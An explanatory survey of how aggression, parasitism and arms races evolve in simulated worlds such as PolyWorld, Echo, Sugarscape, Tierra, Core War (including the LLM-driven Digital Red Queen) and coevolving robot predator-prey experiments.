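In a PolyWorld simulation where falling off the edge was fatal, "dervishes" evolved that stayed away from the edge by constantly turning rapidly. Organisms in PolyWorld look redder the more active their fighting neuron is, so Yaeger could see fighting rise and fall in waves across the dervish populations. Neighbours soon came to fight at similar levels, which reminded him of Tit-for-Tat, the strategy of copying the opponent's last move.

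In more varied populations, some organisms sped away when attacked, and others fought back. Yaeger pointed out that fighting back uses less energy than fighting all the time. Fighting back resembles Maynard Smith and Price's Retaliator, but no one specified this strategy in advance. It evolved through selection from a fighting neuron and a network that could respond to events.

Yaeger identified these behaviours by watching, and he kept changing the program between runs. He didn't count attacks or compare the genes of different types. Organisms could have evolved to scare others off by mimicking the colour of a more aggressive type, but he saw no sign of this. Later PolyWorld research by Yaeger, Olaf Sporns and others focused on the structure and complexity of the evolved networks, not on fighting.

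### Echo

John Holland, who developed genetic algorithms, designed Echo as a general model of ecosystems. *The Ecology of Echo* (Hraber, Jones and Forrest, 1997) describes a version with four resources, the letters a, b, c and d. Agents collect these letters as food, and their genomes are made of the same letters. An agent reproduces once it has stored twice the letters in its genome. In each time step it also has a 10% chance of being taxed one letter of each kind, and it dies if it doesn't have them. An agent that kills another gets all the letters in its victim's genome and store, which it needs to reproduce.

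Agents have tags that others can see and conditions that others can't. An agent attacks if its combat condition matches the beginning of the other's offence tag. If neither attacks, they trade if each one's trading condition matches the other's offence tag. They may also mate, under a similar rule. The experiments began with three types of agent, which Holland based on real insects:

| | Offence tag | Attacks agents with tag | Willing to trade with tag |
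|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | a | d | c |
| Ant | b | a | d |
| Caterpillar | d | c | b |

When a fly meets a caterpillar, the fly attacks because its combat condition, d, matches the caterpillar's offence tag. The caterpillar would attack only an agent tagged c. Ants attack flies and trade with caterpillars.

The program then compares each animal's offence tag with the other's defence tag and awards points. Suppose the fly gets 3 points and the caterpillar 1, so the fly would win three fights in four. An attacked animal may flee first, with a probability equal to its chance of losing, so the caterpillar escapes in 75% of encounters. They fight in the other 25%, and the fly kills the caterpillar in about 19% of encounters and dies in about 6%. At the start of a run, each caterpillar it kills provides 47 letters, 7 from its genome and 40 from its store.

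This escape rule means that a better fighter doesn't necessarily eat more. A fly that would win 90% of fights kills in only 9% of encounters, because most of its opponents flee. An evenly matched fly kills in 25% of encounters but also dies in 25%. The designers' rule therefore makes fighting ability in Echo more useful for safety than for food.

Hraber and colleagues let the agents evolve and compared the results with a version in which chance, rather than the agents' tags, decided whether they fought, traded or mated. In both versions, most genotypes were rare and a few were common, as with species in nature. Larger worlds also had more genotypes, as larger islands have more species, but the increase was much steeper. After 10,000 steps, doubling the area raised the number of genotypes by about 90% with tags and 60% with random interactions, whereas doubling the area of a real island typically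 adds about 19% more species. The tags clearly affected diversity, but we can learn little about fighting from these patterns, since they also appeared when agents fought at random.

An earlier study, which Hraber and colleagues summarise, used Gecko, a modified version of Echo, to simulate plants, herbivores and carnivores without evolution. All three survived only if the animals could choose nutritious prey and the carnivores had fewer chances to attack than the herbivores did.

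In *Is Echo a Complex Adaptive System?*, Smith and Bedau (2000) studied which interactions evolved in a later version of Echo, starting with random genomes instead of Holland's insects. In thousands of runs, the populations usually settled into trading. Sometimes a burst of fighting, which Smith and Bedau called a combat spike, destroyed most of the population. The table describes one typical run of 100,000 time steps at each mutation rate.

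| Chance of mutation | Fighting |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | None |
| 0.001 | No combat spike reported |
| 0.005 | One spike that destroyed the traders, and a smaller one earlier |
| 0.01 | Seven spikes, the longest lasting 400 steps |
| 0.05 | Fighting and trading for about 4,000 steps, then neither until trading returned |

Fighting didn't last, because the fighters could attack one another. In the large spike in combat at a mutation rate of 0.005, the main genotypes had combat conditions that matched their own tags, so agents carrying them attacked their own kind. None of these genotypes survived for more than 20 steps. Like Hawks in a population of Hawks, these fighters met each other more often as they became more common. But Echo didn't settle into a stable mixture of fighters and traders. Each spike ended when a genotype that could avoid combat appeared and its descendants started trading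 again.

After the seventh spike at a mutation rate of 0.01, an agent evolved a combat condition two letters long. This version of Echo compares the combat condition with a separate interaction tag. That tag had only one letter in this population, so the condition matched no agent. Fighting became much less likely, and no further spikes followed.

This is weaker evidence for peaceful exchange than it sounds, because all the agents gave away the same letter, so trading only evened out their stores. Smith and Bedau also varied how often agents interacted, how often they paid tax and how many sites there were, but found no new kinds of behaviour. Holland had hoped that food webs like the one with ants, caterpillars and flies would evolve, but none did. Smith and Bedau acknowledge that their results differ somewhat from those of Hraber and colleagues.

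### Sugarscape

In Sugarscape, which Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell introduced in *Growing Artificial Societies* (1996), agents move around a grid collecting sugar. They differ in how far they can see and how much sugar they need, and any sugar they don't use becomes their wealth. Each agent belongs to one of two tribes, depending on whether its string of cultural tags contains more 0s or 1s. *Sugar Scapes* (2024) sets out the combat rule, which each agent follows on its turn:

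1. The agent looks as far as it can in four directions.
2. It ignores any place occupied by a member of its own tribe, or by a member of the other tribe who is richer than it is.
3. It values each remaining place at the sugar growing there plus, if the place is occupied, the occupant's wealth or a fixed limit, whichever is smaller.
4. It rules out places where it would be open to retaliation.
5. It moves to the most valuable place left, or the nearest of these if several are equal, and collects the reward.

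When an agent moves to an occupied place, the occupant dies. Suppose an agent with 30 sugar can see two places. One is empty and has 4 sugar. The other has 1 sugar and is occupied by a member of the other tribe with a wealth of 25. With no limit on loot, attacking is worth 26, so the agent attacks and ends up with 56. With a limit of 2, attacking is worth 3, so it goes to the empty place. A low limit makes agents prefer undefended food and attack only when little of it is in reach. It also prevents an agent from gaining much wealth with each killing, which would let it attack more and more of the others.

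The limit also makes retaliation a stronger deterrent. An attacker is open to retaliation if another member of the victim's tribe is in view and would be richer than the attacker after the attack. If the empty place in the example were gone and such an agent, with 40 sugar, were nearby, the attacker would be safe from retaliation with no limit, because it would have 56 sugar after the attack, but with a limit of 2 it would have only 33, so it wouldn't attack.

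The combat rule in Sugarscape does not evolve, and every agent always follows it. When Epstein and Axtell let agents reproduce, children could inherit their parents' eyesight and food requirements, but not a greater or lesser readiness to attack. Sugarscape agents avoid retaliation because the rule requires it, whereas retaliation works in Maynard Smith and Price's simulation because Hawks that provoke it do badly. Sugarscape is therefore useful for studying the consequences of a given kind of aggression, but not for testing whether selection would favour it.

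### When does aggression count as having evolved?

If a simulated world has a built-in attack action, the first organisms may fight before any selection has taken place. In PolyWorld, for example, a network with random connections will sometimes activate the fighting neuron. Attacks alone therefore don't show that selection favours aggression. If, after many generations, agents attack more often than they would if attacking made no difference to their success, selection has probably favoured attacking. If they attack less often, selection has probably discouraged it, even if some attacks continue.

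Designers also influence what fighting appears when they decide what an attack does. Yaeger set the value of winning by turning bodies into food, and the fight formula set the risk of losing. These correspond to V and C in the Hawk-Dove game, though neither is a single number in the program. Smith and Bedau say that Echo's basic mechanisms were "installed by fiat rather than emerging through the evolutionary process". The same is true of any world where "fight" is on the list of actions. The main way to avoid this is to let agents build attacks from instructions that have other uses, as programs did in Tierra.

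Even so, selection can change how often agents use a built-in attack, whether they recognise a good opportunity to use it and whether they strike back. The best evidence comes from changing one rule at a time and measuring the attacks that evolve, as Yaeger began to do when he removed the food from dead bodies.

### Attacks in a world of 60,000 agents

*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues, 2025) reports such measurements from a much larger world. Agents on a grid need water, energy and biomass, the material of their bodies. They have no goal or score, and each child inherits a slightly altered copy of its parent's neural network. An attack kills every agent in the three-by-three square in front of the attacker. Victims drop what they were carrying, and the attacker can then eat it. The program places newborns behind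 their parents, where a parent can't attack them without turning round.

The researchers compared agents that could see their surroundings with blind agents that could sense only their direction and the resources in their own cell. They ran four simulations of each kind at each size, most of them for two million steps.

| Grid | Agents | Average population | Share of actions that are attacks | Kills per attack |
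|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024 | Sighted | 63,198 | 1.5% | 0.73 |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | Blind | 22,788 | 6.5% | 0.24 |
| 512 × 512 | Sighted | 16,345 | 1.5% | 0.75 |
| 512 × 512 | Blind | 7,323 | 4.5% | 0.38 |
| 256 × 256 | Sighted | 4,213 | 1.4% | 0.76 |
| 256 × 256 | Blind | 2,473 | 2.1% | 0.69 |

Agents have nine possible actions, so if they chose at random, about 11% of their actions would be attacks. Selection reduced attacking below that level in every world in the table, most of all among sighted agents. But attacks were still a serious danger. Multiplying the last two columns gives a rough death rate, which in the largest world was about 1.1% of sighted agents and 1.6% of blind agents per step. At 1.1%, an agent would last about 90 steps on average before another killed it.

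Bejjani and colleagues interpret the sighted agents' rarer but deadlier attacks as a sign of specialised predation. Crowding may explain part of the difference in deadliness. In the largest world, sighted agents occupied about 6% of the cells. If they were evenly spread, an attack at a random moment would kill 0.54 agents on average, compared with the observed 0.73. For blind agents, the expected figure is 0.20 and the observed figure 0.24. Sighted agents therefore did better than chance, but not by as much as the table suggests. A sighted agent that attacked only when another was in range would average about 1.3 kills per attack. This comparison would understate sighted agents' aim if they kept away from each other, which Bejjani and colleagues think they may have learned to do. Blind agents sometimes gathered in clusters, where even a badly timed attack can be deadly.

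How far the agents could see also affected how often they attacked. Agents with a view of three by three cells attacked about as often as blind agents. Widening the view from seven by seven to nine by nine made little difference.

In a separate experiment on the 256 × 256 grid, Bejjani and colleagues weakened attacks, which normally did 10 points of damage, enough to kill at once. When they reduced the damage to 5, agents evolved to attack much less often, killed fewer victims per attack and spent more time looking for food, and their populations grew. A further cut to 2.5 had a smaller effect.

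Stronger weapons thus led to more attacks, whereas in the Hawk-Dove game they lead to fewer. A Hawk risks injury, but in this world a victim killed with one blow can't hit back. This resembles Maynard Smith and Price's case in which whoever strikes first usually wins.

Dead bodies contained food in every variation that Bejjani and colleagues report, so agents might have evolved to attack for a meal, to get rid of competitors, or both. They varied the food supply only in a world without attacks, so that experiment can't show whether scarcity makes agents more violent. The larger grids started with proportionally more agents, so comparing grid sizes doesn't test the effect of crowding.

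### Do simulated creatures spare their relatives?

Yaeger suggested in 1994 that researchers could measure whether organisms attack relatives less often than strangers. Inclusive fitness theory predicts they will, at least if relatives aren't also their closest competitors. Testing this requires a world where organisms can recognize their relatives or usually live near them.

Ge and Cheng's grid world has some of what such a test would need. Each cell's network receives a count of nearby relatives, based on how similar the cells are in one inherited chemical trait. Each cell also has a number that determines how it treats other species. It cooperates if the number is above zero and attacks otherwise. If two cells attack each other, the one with more energy wins, and if their energy is equal, each has a 50% chance of dying.

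But the simulation's rules make it hard to draw conclusions about kinship. Every 50 steps, the program turns each separate cluster of a species into a new species, so two closely related cells can become potential enemies because a gap opened between their clusters. An attack between relatives might therefore reflect how the program labels species rather than any advantage from harming kin. Ge and Cheng also report an error in the program that can make cells choose mates using outdated information, which may have affected the populations they saved.

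*Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (2024) studies how helping relatives evolves. Up to 2,500 agents live on a 100 × 100 grid, where they eat plants and can feed each other, and they can't reproduce until they are 100 steps old. The feeding that evolved is evidence that kin selection can work in such a world without a programmed goal, but it isn't evidence that the agents would also have spared relatives in a fight. Both behaviours depend on relatedness, but an agent can withhold help from its neighbours without attacking them.

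### Worlds with language models

Some recent simulations use language models to control the agents. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a world similar to Sugarscape in which agents can attack or share. Their behaviour depended on the model. Agents using Gemini-2.5-Flash attacked less when they shared more. Agents using GPT-4.1-mini settled down once they had plenty of energy and could have no more offspring, while those using GPT-4o kept exploring.

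The agents in *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) are prehistoric hunter-gatherers who can rob and fight each other. They lose health over time and from injuries in hunting or conflict, and regain it by eating. Plants are safe to gather but provide little food, while animals provide more but are dangerous to hunt. Researchers can adjust how plentiful plants and animals are and how quickly they return, so the world would suit experiments on scarcity.

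In both worlds, however, the agents start with habits their language models acquired in training. If they attack when food runs out, the simulation may show how a model responds to a description of hunger, but not that attackers left more descendants. To show that, researchers would have to let agents vary in how readily they attack, let them pass this trait on to their offspring, and track it over many generations.

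## What happens when programs evolve to destroy one another?

Core War is a game in which short programs, called warriors, share a computer's memory and try to make each other crash. Unlike PolyWorld, Echo and Sugarscape, it has no built-in attack action, so warriors have to put together their attacks from ordinary instructions for copying, adding and jumping. A. K. Dewdney introduced the game in *Scientific American* in 1984, but the idea is older. *Darwin, a Game of Survival of the Fittest among Programs* reproduces the 1961 rules of a similar game from Bell Laboratories.

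### How one program kills another

The memory is a ring, usually of 8,000 cells, and each cell holds one instruction. Two programs start at random positions, and neither is given the other's location. They take turns executing one instruction. A program can write to any cell, including those its opponent occupies. One instruction, DAT, only stores data, and a program that tries to execute it crashes. To kill its opponent, a program therefore has to put a DAT, or something equally fatal, where the opponent is about to run. If both are still running when time runs out, they tie.

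A program can also split into several processes, or threads, that run different parts of the memory. The threads share the program's turns, so a program with four threads runs each one every fourth turn. The program dies only when all its threads are dead.

Corewar Docs' *Strategies* compares the three main ways to fight to rock, paper and scissors:

- Bombers scatter DATs through the memory without looking for the opponent. The first one, Dwarf, is four instructions long and bombs every fourth cell. Each bomb takes three turns, so Dwarf needs 6,000 turns to get round the ring, and it will hit any program that stays in four or more consecutive cells. It never damages itself, because the only one of its own cells that it hits is the one where it stores the bomb.
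- Replicators keep copying themselves to new places, and each copy has its own threads.
- Scanners search the memory for signs of another program, then bomb that area heavily.

Replicators tend to beat bombers because a bomb destroys only one copy. The remaining copies then get more turns each, and eventually they overwrite the bomber. Scanners tend to beat replicators by planting instructions that make them split uncontrollably, so that they waste most of their turns on useless threads. Bombers tend to beat scanners because every bomb looks like a possible opponent to a scanner, and because scanners are usually long programs that are easy to hit. The three form an intransitive cycle, so the best way to attack depends on which other programs are in memory.

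### Core War without the war

*Core-Evolution* (Rasmussen, Feldberg and colleagues, 1989) used the language of Core War but dropped the aim of killing other programs. The system, later known as Coreworld, didn't score programs. The researchers filled a ring of memory with random instructions and let it run. Copying sometimes introduced errors, new threads appeared at random, and an instruction could run only if its neighbourhood had enough of a computing resource. Programs written for Core War contests didn't last, because the errors and stray threads broke them.

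When resources were plentiful and the simulation started with a simple self-copying program, mixtures of two instructions, MOV and SPL, sometimes took over. MOV copies the contents of one memory cell to another, and SPL starts a new thread. The MOVs copied both instructions, and the SPLs supplied the threads to run them. In one run, there were more than 800 copies of each instruction, and together they filled over a third of the memory. Errors did little harm because no single copy was essential.

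Rasmussen and colleagues call these structures cooperative, but the word refers only to how the two instructions depended on each other. As the mixture spread, it overwrote whatever it met. Code can therefore destroy other code just by reproducing, even if it gains nothing from the destruction. The system then stopped producing anything new, which Rasmussen and colleagues attributed to the small set of instructions and to how easily more sophisticated structures broke.

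### Breeding better warriors

Other researchers kept the aim of killing and tried to evolve programs that were good at it. Perry (1991) reported in *Core Wars Genetics* that random code could become successful in a few generations, though Andersen (2001) described the work as a single generation bred from existing programs. Andersen's *The Garden* evolved populations of up to a thousand programs, some of them for hundreds of generations.

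Andersen used the usual Core War scoring of 3 points for a win, 1 for a tie and none for a loss. A fight between equals is worth 1.5 points on average, more than a tie, so this scoring favours fighting. But populations that competed only among themselves often evolved only to run a harmless instruction over and over. Most random programs crash by themselves, so a program gained many points just by staying alive, while wins were rare and added little.

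One population of 100 evolved like this for four days. Its best program was completely stable, but scored only 4.5 out of 300 against a standard set of 12 human-written opponents. Most decent human-written programs score over 100.

Two changes made attacks evolve. The first added instructions that automatically move to the next address each time they run, which makes a bombing loop much simpler to build. With these instructions, a population of only 50 produced a stable bomber that scored 14 by the third generation. The second change made the programs fight human-written opponents instead of one another. Programs that sat still did badly against these opponents, and sophisticated attacks evolved even without the added instructions.

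Selection can therefore favour attacking without producing any attackers, if even a crude attack is too hard to reach by mutation.

Andersen also evolved a program against a single opponent, a human-written scanner called Rave. It won 50% of its battles with Rave and tied another 30%, while nearly all the other evolved programs lost 80–100% of theirs. It was a simple bomber whose main adaptation was spacing its bombs to suit Rave's length. Against the standard opponents it scored 57, which was respectable for an evolved program but well below a good human-written one. Andersen's explanation was that the parts of a successful program depend closely on each other's timing, so evolution can't easily improve one part at a time.

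Evolution produced better results in smaller memories. In *Exploiting co-evolution and a modified island model to climb the Core War hill* (2003), Corno, Sanchez and Squillero found that coevolution was essential early in the search but could mislead it towards the end. In August 2004, their program White Noise became the first machine-made champion of a leading contest for small memories. They report in *Evolving Assembly Programs* (2005) that it held the title for nine months and beat more than 70 human-written challengers, even though its code was public. Their method could incorporate existing code, so this success isn't evidence that a champion can evolve from scratch.

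*Evolving Warriors for the Nano Core* (Sanchez Sanchez, Schillaci and Squillero, 2006) describes two programs evolved for an even more restricted contest. One had the same structure as the reigning champion, and the other used a new strategy that relied on modifying its own code.

### When programs can't overwrite each other

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) considered Core War programs unlikely to evolve, partly because almost any change to ordinary machine code breaks it. He also noted that programs in such systems destroy one another on contact. His own system, Tierra, used a more forgiving language and gave each program sole write access to its own block of memory, though other programs could still read and run the code there.

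Tierra did not score its programs either. Ray put a single self-copying program, 80 instructions long, into a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. Once its descendants had filled most of the memory, a part of the system called the reaper began removing programs, generally the oldest first, though programs that made errors were removed sooner.

Programs soon evolved to exploit one another. A mutation in one marker could make a program miscalculate its own length and copy only its first 45 instructions. The offspring had no copying code, but they could run a neighbour's. These parasites didn't harm their hosts directly, but they could reproduce faster because they were shorter. When parasites became too common, many couldn't find a host, made errors and died, so the numbers of hosts and parasites rose and fell in cycles.

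Some hosts, 79 instructions long, then evolved resistance, and a 51-instruction parasite evolved a way around it. When a parasite ran the copying code of certain other hosts, the host kept control of the parasite's processor and replaced the parasite's location and length with its own, so the parasite made copies of the host from then on.

These "hyper-parasites" drove the parasites to extinction, which left populations of close relatives. Programs then evolved that could reproduce only next to others like themselves. Cheaters of 27 instructions also evolved, which sat between these programs and seized control of execution as it passed between them.

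Parasitism and theft both used instructions for jumping and copying that the first program needed anyway, and no one had put either on a list of actions. Protecting memory from overwriting didn't prevent conflict, but it made a living neighbour more useful than a dead one, since a parasite can't reproduce without a host nearby. Parasites could also help preserve variety. When Ray ran 20 sizes of host together without mutation, only the eight smallest survived. In a slightly longer run that included a parasite, 16 sizes survived, counting the parasite.

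Tierra also uses a different language from Core War, has a reaper and keeps no score, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of protecting memory. The contrast is still consistent with Andersen's experiments, where small changes to what programs could do had a large effect on whether they attacked.

### Digital Red Queen

Random mutation had made little progress on full-size memories. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) replaced it with a language model, GPT-4.1 mini. They gave the model a description of Core War, a manual for its language and some example programs, and asked it to write new warriors or improve existing ones. The title refers to the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, that species must keep evolving just to keep up with their competitors.

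Evolution proceeds in rounds. The first round looks for a program that beats a given starting program, the second for one that does well against both of these, and so on. All the opponents fight in the same memory at once. Within each round, the method works like this:

1. It sorts programs by how many threads they start and how many different memory cells they access, and keeps only the best of each kind.
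2. It picks one of these at random, and the language model alters it.
3. It scores the altered program in 20 simulated battles, each with new starting positions and lasting up to 80,000 time steps.
4. If the altered program scores higher than the current best of its kind, it takes that program's place.

At the end of the round, the highest-scoring program becomes the champion and joins the opponents for the next round. Earlier champions don't change. Keeping different kinds of program matters, because evolution did significantly worse when all the programs competed for a single place.

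Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round against each of 294 human-written programs, with 1,000 alterations per round.

| Programs tested | Result against the 294 human-written programs |
|---|---|
| One program written by the model without evolution | Beat 1.7% on average |
| The model's best attempts out of eight | Together beat 22.1% |
| Evolved programs, one for each opponent | Together beat 89.1%, and beat or tied 96.3% |
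| One evolved program alone | Beat or tied 27.9% on average |

The 96.3% is the share of opponents that at least one of the evolved programs could beat or tie. Most of these programs were specialists, like Andersen's anti-Rave bomber. The gap between the first and third rows also shows that the programs' success depended on selection among the language model's variations, not just on what the model could already write.

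The researchers then ran many rounds from each of 96 starting programs and tested the champions against 317 human-written programs. On average, champions from later rounds beat or tied more of the human-written programs, although the researchers never used these results to select programs during evolution. One of the strongest champions beat 80.1% of the human-written programs and tied another 4.4%.

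Champions from separate runs also came to behave more alike, as measured by their scores against each of the 317 opponents, although their code did not become more similar. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the independent evolution of eyes or wings in different animals. The trend was weak and appeared only in averages over many runs. At the observed rate, full convergence would take an exponentially large number of rounds. Champions within a run also changed less and less, partly because each new opponent makes up a smaller share of a growing set of opponents.

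A simple statistical model given only a numerical summary of a program's text could still predict about 46% of the variation in how many human-written opponents the program would beat or tie.

Circular relationships like the one between bombers, replicators and scanners also appeared among the champions, but there were 77% fewer of them when each round included up to ten past champions instead of only the latest.

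### How much of the violence comes from the scoring?

In every experiment, Kumar and colleagues spread N points evenly over the length of a battle between N programs, and the programs still running at each moment shared that moment's points equally. In a duel, two programs that both survive to the end get 1 point each. If one kills the other halfway through, the killer gets 1.5 points (0.5 for the first half and 1 for the second) and the victim gets 0.5.

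A program that kills its rival after a fraction f of the battle gets 2 − f, and the rival gets f. The two scores add up to 2, so a program can raise its score only by lowering its rival's, as with relative payoff.

The duel is a Hawk-Dove game with no penalty for injury. Suppose any death comes at time f. Each program is sure of f points, and the contested prize is V = 2(1 − f). The loser forfeits its share of the prize but nothing more, so the injury penalty, C, is zero and Hawks take over. Under this rule, an attack that works is an advantage in a duel unless preparing it makes the program easier to kill.

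When more programs share the memory, each has less incentive to kill, because the rule rewards a program for outliving others whether or not it killed them. Suppose there are ten programs and one kills another halfway through. The killer's score rises only from 1 to about 1.06, and the eight bystanders gain just as much. If nine of the ten are dead by halfway, the survivor gets 5.5, whether it killed them all or left them to kill each other.

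The programs that evolved fit this reading. The best tended to start many threads but access little of the memory, whereas a bomber like Dwarf would write all over it. Having many threads makes a program hard to kill, because an opponent has to stop every one of them. Covering a lot of memory worked well mainly for programs with few threads. This evidence is rough, because it averages scores from battles against different opponents, which Kumar and colleagues acknowledge isn't strictly justified.

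The strongest programs did more than survive. The one that beat 80.1% of human-written opponents tied with just 4.4%, whereas a program that was only hard to kill would have tied with every opponent that also survived to the end. Human-written warriors presumably seldom crash by themselves, so it must have killed many of them. It faced opponents that people had designed to kill, and destroying such an opponent is a form of self-defence under almost any scoring system.

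Sakana AI developed the method with researchers at MIT, and its summary, *Digital Red Queen*, presents Core War as a safe setting for studying how competing AI systems might evolve. Clark goes further in *Import AI 440* and expects the world to look a lot like Core War, with millions of AI agents competing in areas such as cybersecurity and the economy. But the scoring here rewards destruction by giving survivors every point a dead program would have received, and other forms of competition need not do so.

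Changing that rule would be the most direct test of how much violence it causes. If each program earned 1 point for surviving the whole battle, regardless of what happened to the others, killing a harmless rival halfway through the battle would no longer raise the killer's score from 1 to 1.5. Killing would still be useful against opponents likely to strike first. If attacks on harmless programs continued to evolve, they would need another explanation, such as the accidental overwriting in Coreworld.

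## Do evolved opponents keep improving or go round in circles?

A warrior bred to beat a fixed set of human-written programs faces the same opponents in every generation. If its opponents are evolving too, every improvement on one side changes what the other side needs. Biologists call this coevolution. Dawkins and Krebs (1979), in *Arms races between and within species*, described how it can turn into an arms race. Faster foxes leave more offspring, which favours faster rabbits, which in turn favours still faster foxes. Members of one species can also race each other, as when stags evolve larger and larger antlers. A species under strong selection may out-evolve one under weak selection. Rabbits are under stronger selection than foxes in the chase, because a rabbit that loses dies while a fox that loses only misses a meal. Dawkins and Krebs called this the life-dinner principle.

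Escalation is only one possible outcome of an evolutionary arms race. Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, quote four others from Dawkins and Krebs. One side may drive the other to extinction. One side may reach its best possible design and prevent the other from reaching its own. Both may get stuck at a point where any small change makes them worse. Or the race may cycle forever, with each side abandoning and later rediscovering strategies.

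### Why the win rate hides progress

The win rate doesn't show whether evolved opponents are improving or going round in circles. If simulated predators catch half their prey in both generation 10 and generation 100, both species may have become much more skilful, neither may have changed, or both may have got worse.

Simione and Nolfi's own experiment shows that predators can improve while their scores fall. They evolved simulated robots for 150,000 generations to chase or to escape. A predator scored between 0 and 1, with more for a quicker capture, and the prey scored 1 minus that. Predators' scores against the prey of their own time fell during the run. The last generation of predators scored only about 0.25 against its contemporaries but about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. The predators had therefore improved a great deal, but the prey had stayed ahead of them.

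*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) adopts a distinction between three kinds of progress. Local progress is improvement against current opponents, historical progress is against earlier ones, and global progress is against all possible opponents, including kinds an individual's ancestors never met.

In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller introduced a test for historical progress, in which the best individual from each generation is saved and competes against its opponents' ancestors. *Co-evolving predator and prey robots* (Nolfi and Floreano, 1998) describes an extension called the master tournament, which adds opponents from later generations. Opponents that evolved independently, in a separate run, give a better indication of global progress.

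### A cycle of three strategies

Suppose fighters can use three specialised styles. Rush gets past the guard of a fighter that relies on Reach, Reach catches a fighter that relies on Dodge, and Dodge lets a Rush go by. A fourth style, All-round, has a small advantage over each of them. These are invented win rates:

| Win rate of | against Rush | against Reach | against Dodge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
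| Rush | 50% | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Reach | 20% | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Dodge | 80% | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| All-round | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

All the fighters start with Rush, and selection keeps only the style that does best against the current one. Dodge wins 80% of its fights against Rush and replaces it. Reach then replaces Dodge, and a generation later Rush replaces Reach, returning the population to where it started. Each generation beats the previous one 80% of the time, which looks like rapid progress. But the Reach fighters beat the original Rush fighters only 20% of the time, because the skill of handling Rush disappeared with Dodge.

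All-round is never selected, because its 60% against the current opponent is always lower than the best specialist's 80%. It would win if selection compared the styles' results against all three earlier champions, because it averages 60% and the specialists average 50%. It would also win if selection kept a mix of styles. Under the replicator equation, a few All-round fighters in a mixed population would eventually take over, since any gain one specialist makes against another is the other's loss. The forgetting in this example therefore comes from both testing against only the current opponent and discarding every style but one.

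### Creatures that competed for a cube

In 1994, a year before Cliff and Miller published their test, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures that competed in pairs for a cube. Their bodies were jointed blocks that moved under simulated gravity and friction. Genes determined the blocks, the joints and the neural circuits that controlled them, so bodies and controllers evolved together. Some of the creatures' sensors responded to the cube and others to the opponent.

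The creatures started on opposite sides of the cube, and the program measured their distances from it after eight seconds. If a creature's distance was d₁ and its opponent's was d₂, the creature scored

1 + (d₂ − d₁)/(d₁ + d₂)

A creature 1 unit from the cube, with an opponent 3 units away, scores 1.5 and the opponent 0.5. Its score rises to about 1.71 if it either halves its own distance or stays where it is and pushes the opponent out to 6 units. Only the ratio between the distances matters, so pushing a rival away is worth as much as getting closer. The two scores always added up to 2, as in a *Digital Red Queen* duel, and the rule included no penalty for injury. If both creatures touched the cube, the one that surrounded it more did better.

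Populations typically contained 300 creatures, and the best fifth survived each generation. Most runs had two species, and each creature faced the best member of the other species from the previous generation. Narrow tests of this kind lead to forgetting in the three-style example.

Some creatures evolved to interfere with their opponents. One nudged the cube aside and then pinned down a smaller rival, and another jabbed at its opponent before curling around the cube. Others covered the cube with their bodies or walked away with it. Sims then had the best creatures from many runs compete against each other. The winner, which knocked the cube aside with one arm and caught it with the other, narrowly beat an arm-like creature that used its light sensors to follow the cube. The rule rewarded pushing an opponent away as much as approaching the cube, but the two best creatures succeeded mainly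 by controlling the cube.

In some runs the lead changed hands many times, while in others one species stayed ahead. Some counter-tactics worked for only a few generations before the other species overcame them with a minor adjustment. Others defeated the original tactic permanently, which suggests some real escalation. But Sims judged the runs mainly by watching them and did not systematically test later creatures against earlier ones, so there is no measure of how much either species improved overall.

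### Robots that chased and escaped

In 1996 Cliff and Miller reported simulations of pursuit in which the animals' eyes and neural networks evolved. Pursuers usually evolved eyes at the front, like cheetahs, while evaders evolved eyes that pointed sideways or backwards, like gazelles. Both were good at their tasks, but each was specialised to deal with its opponents' current tactics. Nolfi and Floreano found no sign in these results that either side was becoming more generally skilled, though the published data were too limited to show whether the strategies had cycled.

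Nolfi and Floreano's experiments used two small wheeled robots in a walled arena 47 centimetres square. The predator had a camera. The prey could detect objects only within about 3 or 4 centimetres, but could move twice as fast as the predator. The predator won if it touched the prey within 500 time steps, and otherwise the prey won. Populations of 100 predators and 100 prey evolved in simulation for 100 generations. Each robot competed against the best opponents from the ten previous generations. Nolfi and Floreano ran the experiment ten times. A repetition on real robots produced similar dynamics.

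On average, performance in the master tournament didn't rise. The robots' behaviour explains why. Each species alternated between two broad strategies, and this table shows which side usually had the advantage:

| | Prey stays still or near a wall | Prey keeps moving fast |
|---|---|---|
| Predator chases | Predator | Prey |
| Predator waits for the prey to come close | Prey | Predator |

No combination of predator and prey strategies is stable, because the losing side can always gain by switching. When predators chase, prey that keep moving escape because they are faster than the predators. Predators then do better by waiting for prey to run into them. Against waiting predators, prey are safe if they stay still, but that makes chasing work again.

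In the best run, fast-moving prey appeared in generation 21, disappeared 15 generations later, and returned in generations 58 and 98. Waiting predators appeared in generation 10, gave way to chasers after 28 generations, and returned in generation 57. Testing against the last ten generations of opponents didn't prevent forgetting, partly because a strategy could last for 15 or 28 generations, so those ten might contain no example of the alternative.

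The prey usually switched strategies first, and Nolfi and Floreano suspected that poor sensors were the reason. Prey that couldn't see a predator coming could improve their escape only so far, and after that a sudden change of strategy was more useful. When Nolfi and Floreano gave the prey a camera with a 240-degree view, both species improved over the generations, because better sensors made it possible to refine a strategy instead of replacing it.

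More varied surroundings helped less. In a version with five arenas that differed in shape, size and obstacles, average performance rose slightly for about 20 generations and then levelled off. The arenas were varied because some skills, such as avoiding obstacles, remain useful whatever the opponent does, so a change of strategy that loses them should be less likely to succeed.

Nolfi and Floreano also expected learning during a robot's life to reduce cycling, because a robot that could adjust to its current opponent would gain less from an inherited change of strategy. Cycles might also help such learning evolve, by favouring robots that needed only small changes to switch strategies. None of the robots in these experiments could learn, so the results don't test either prediction.

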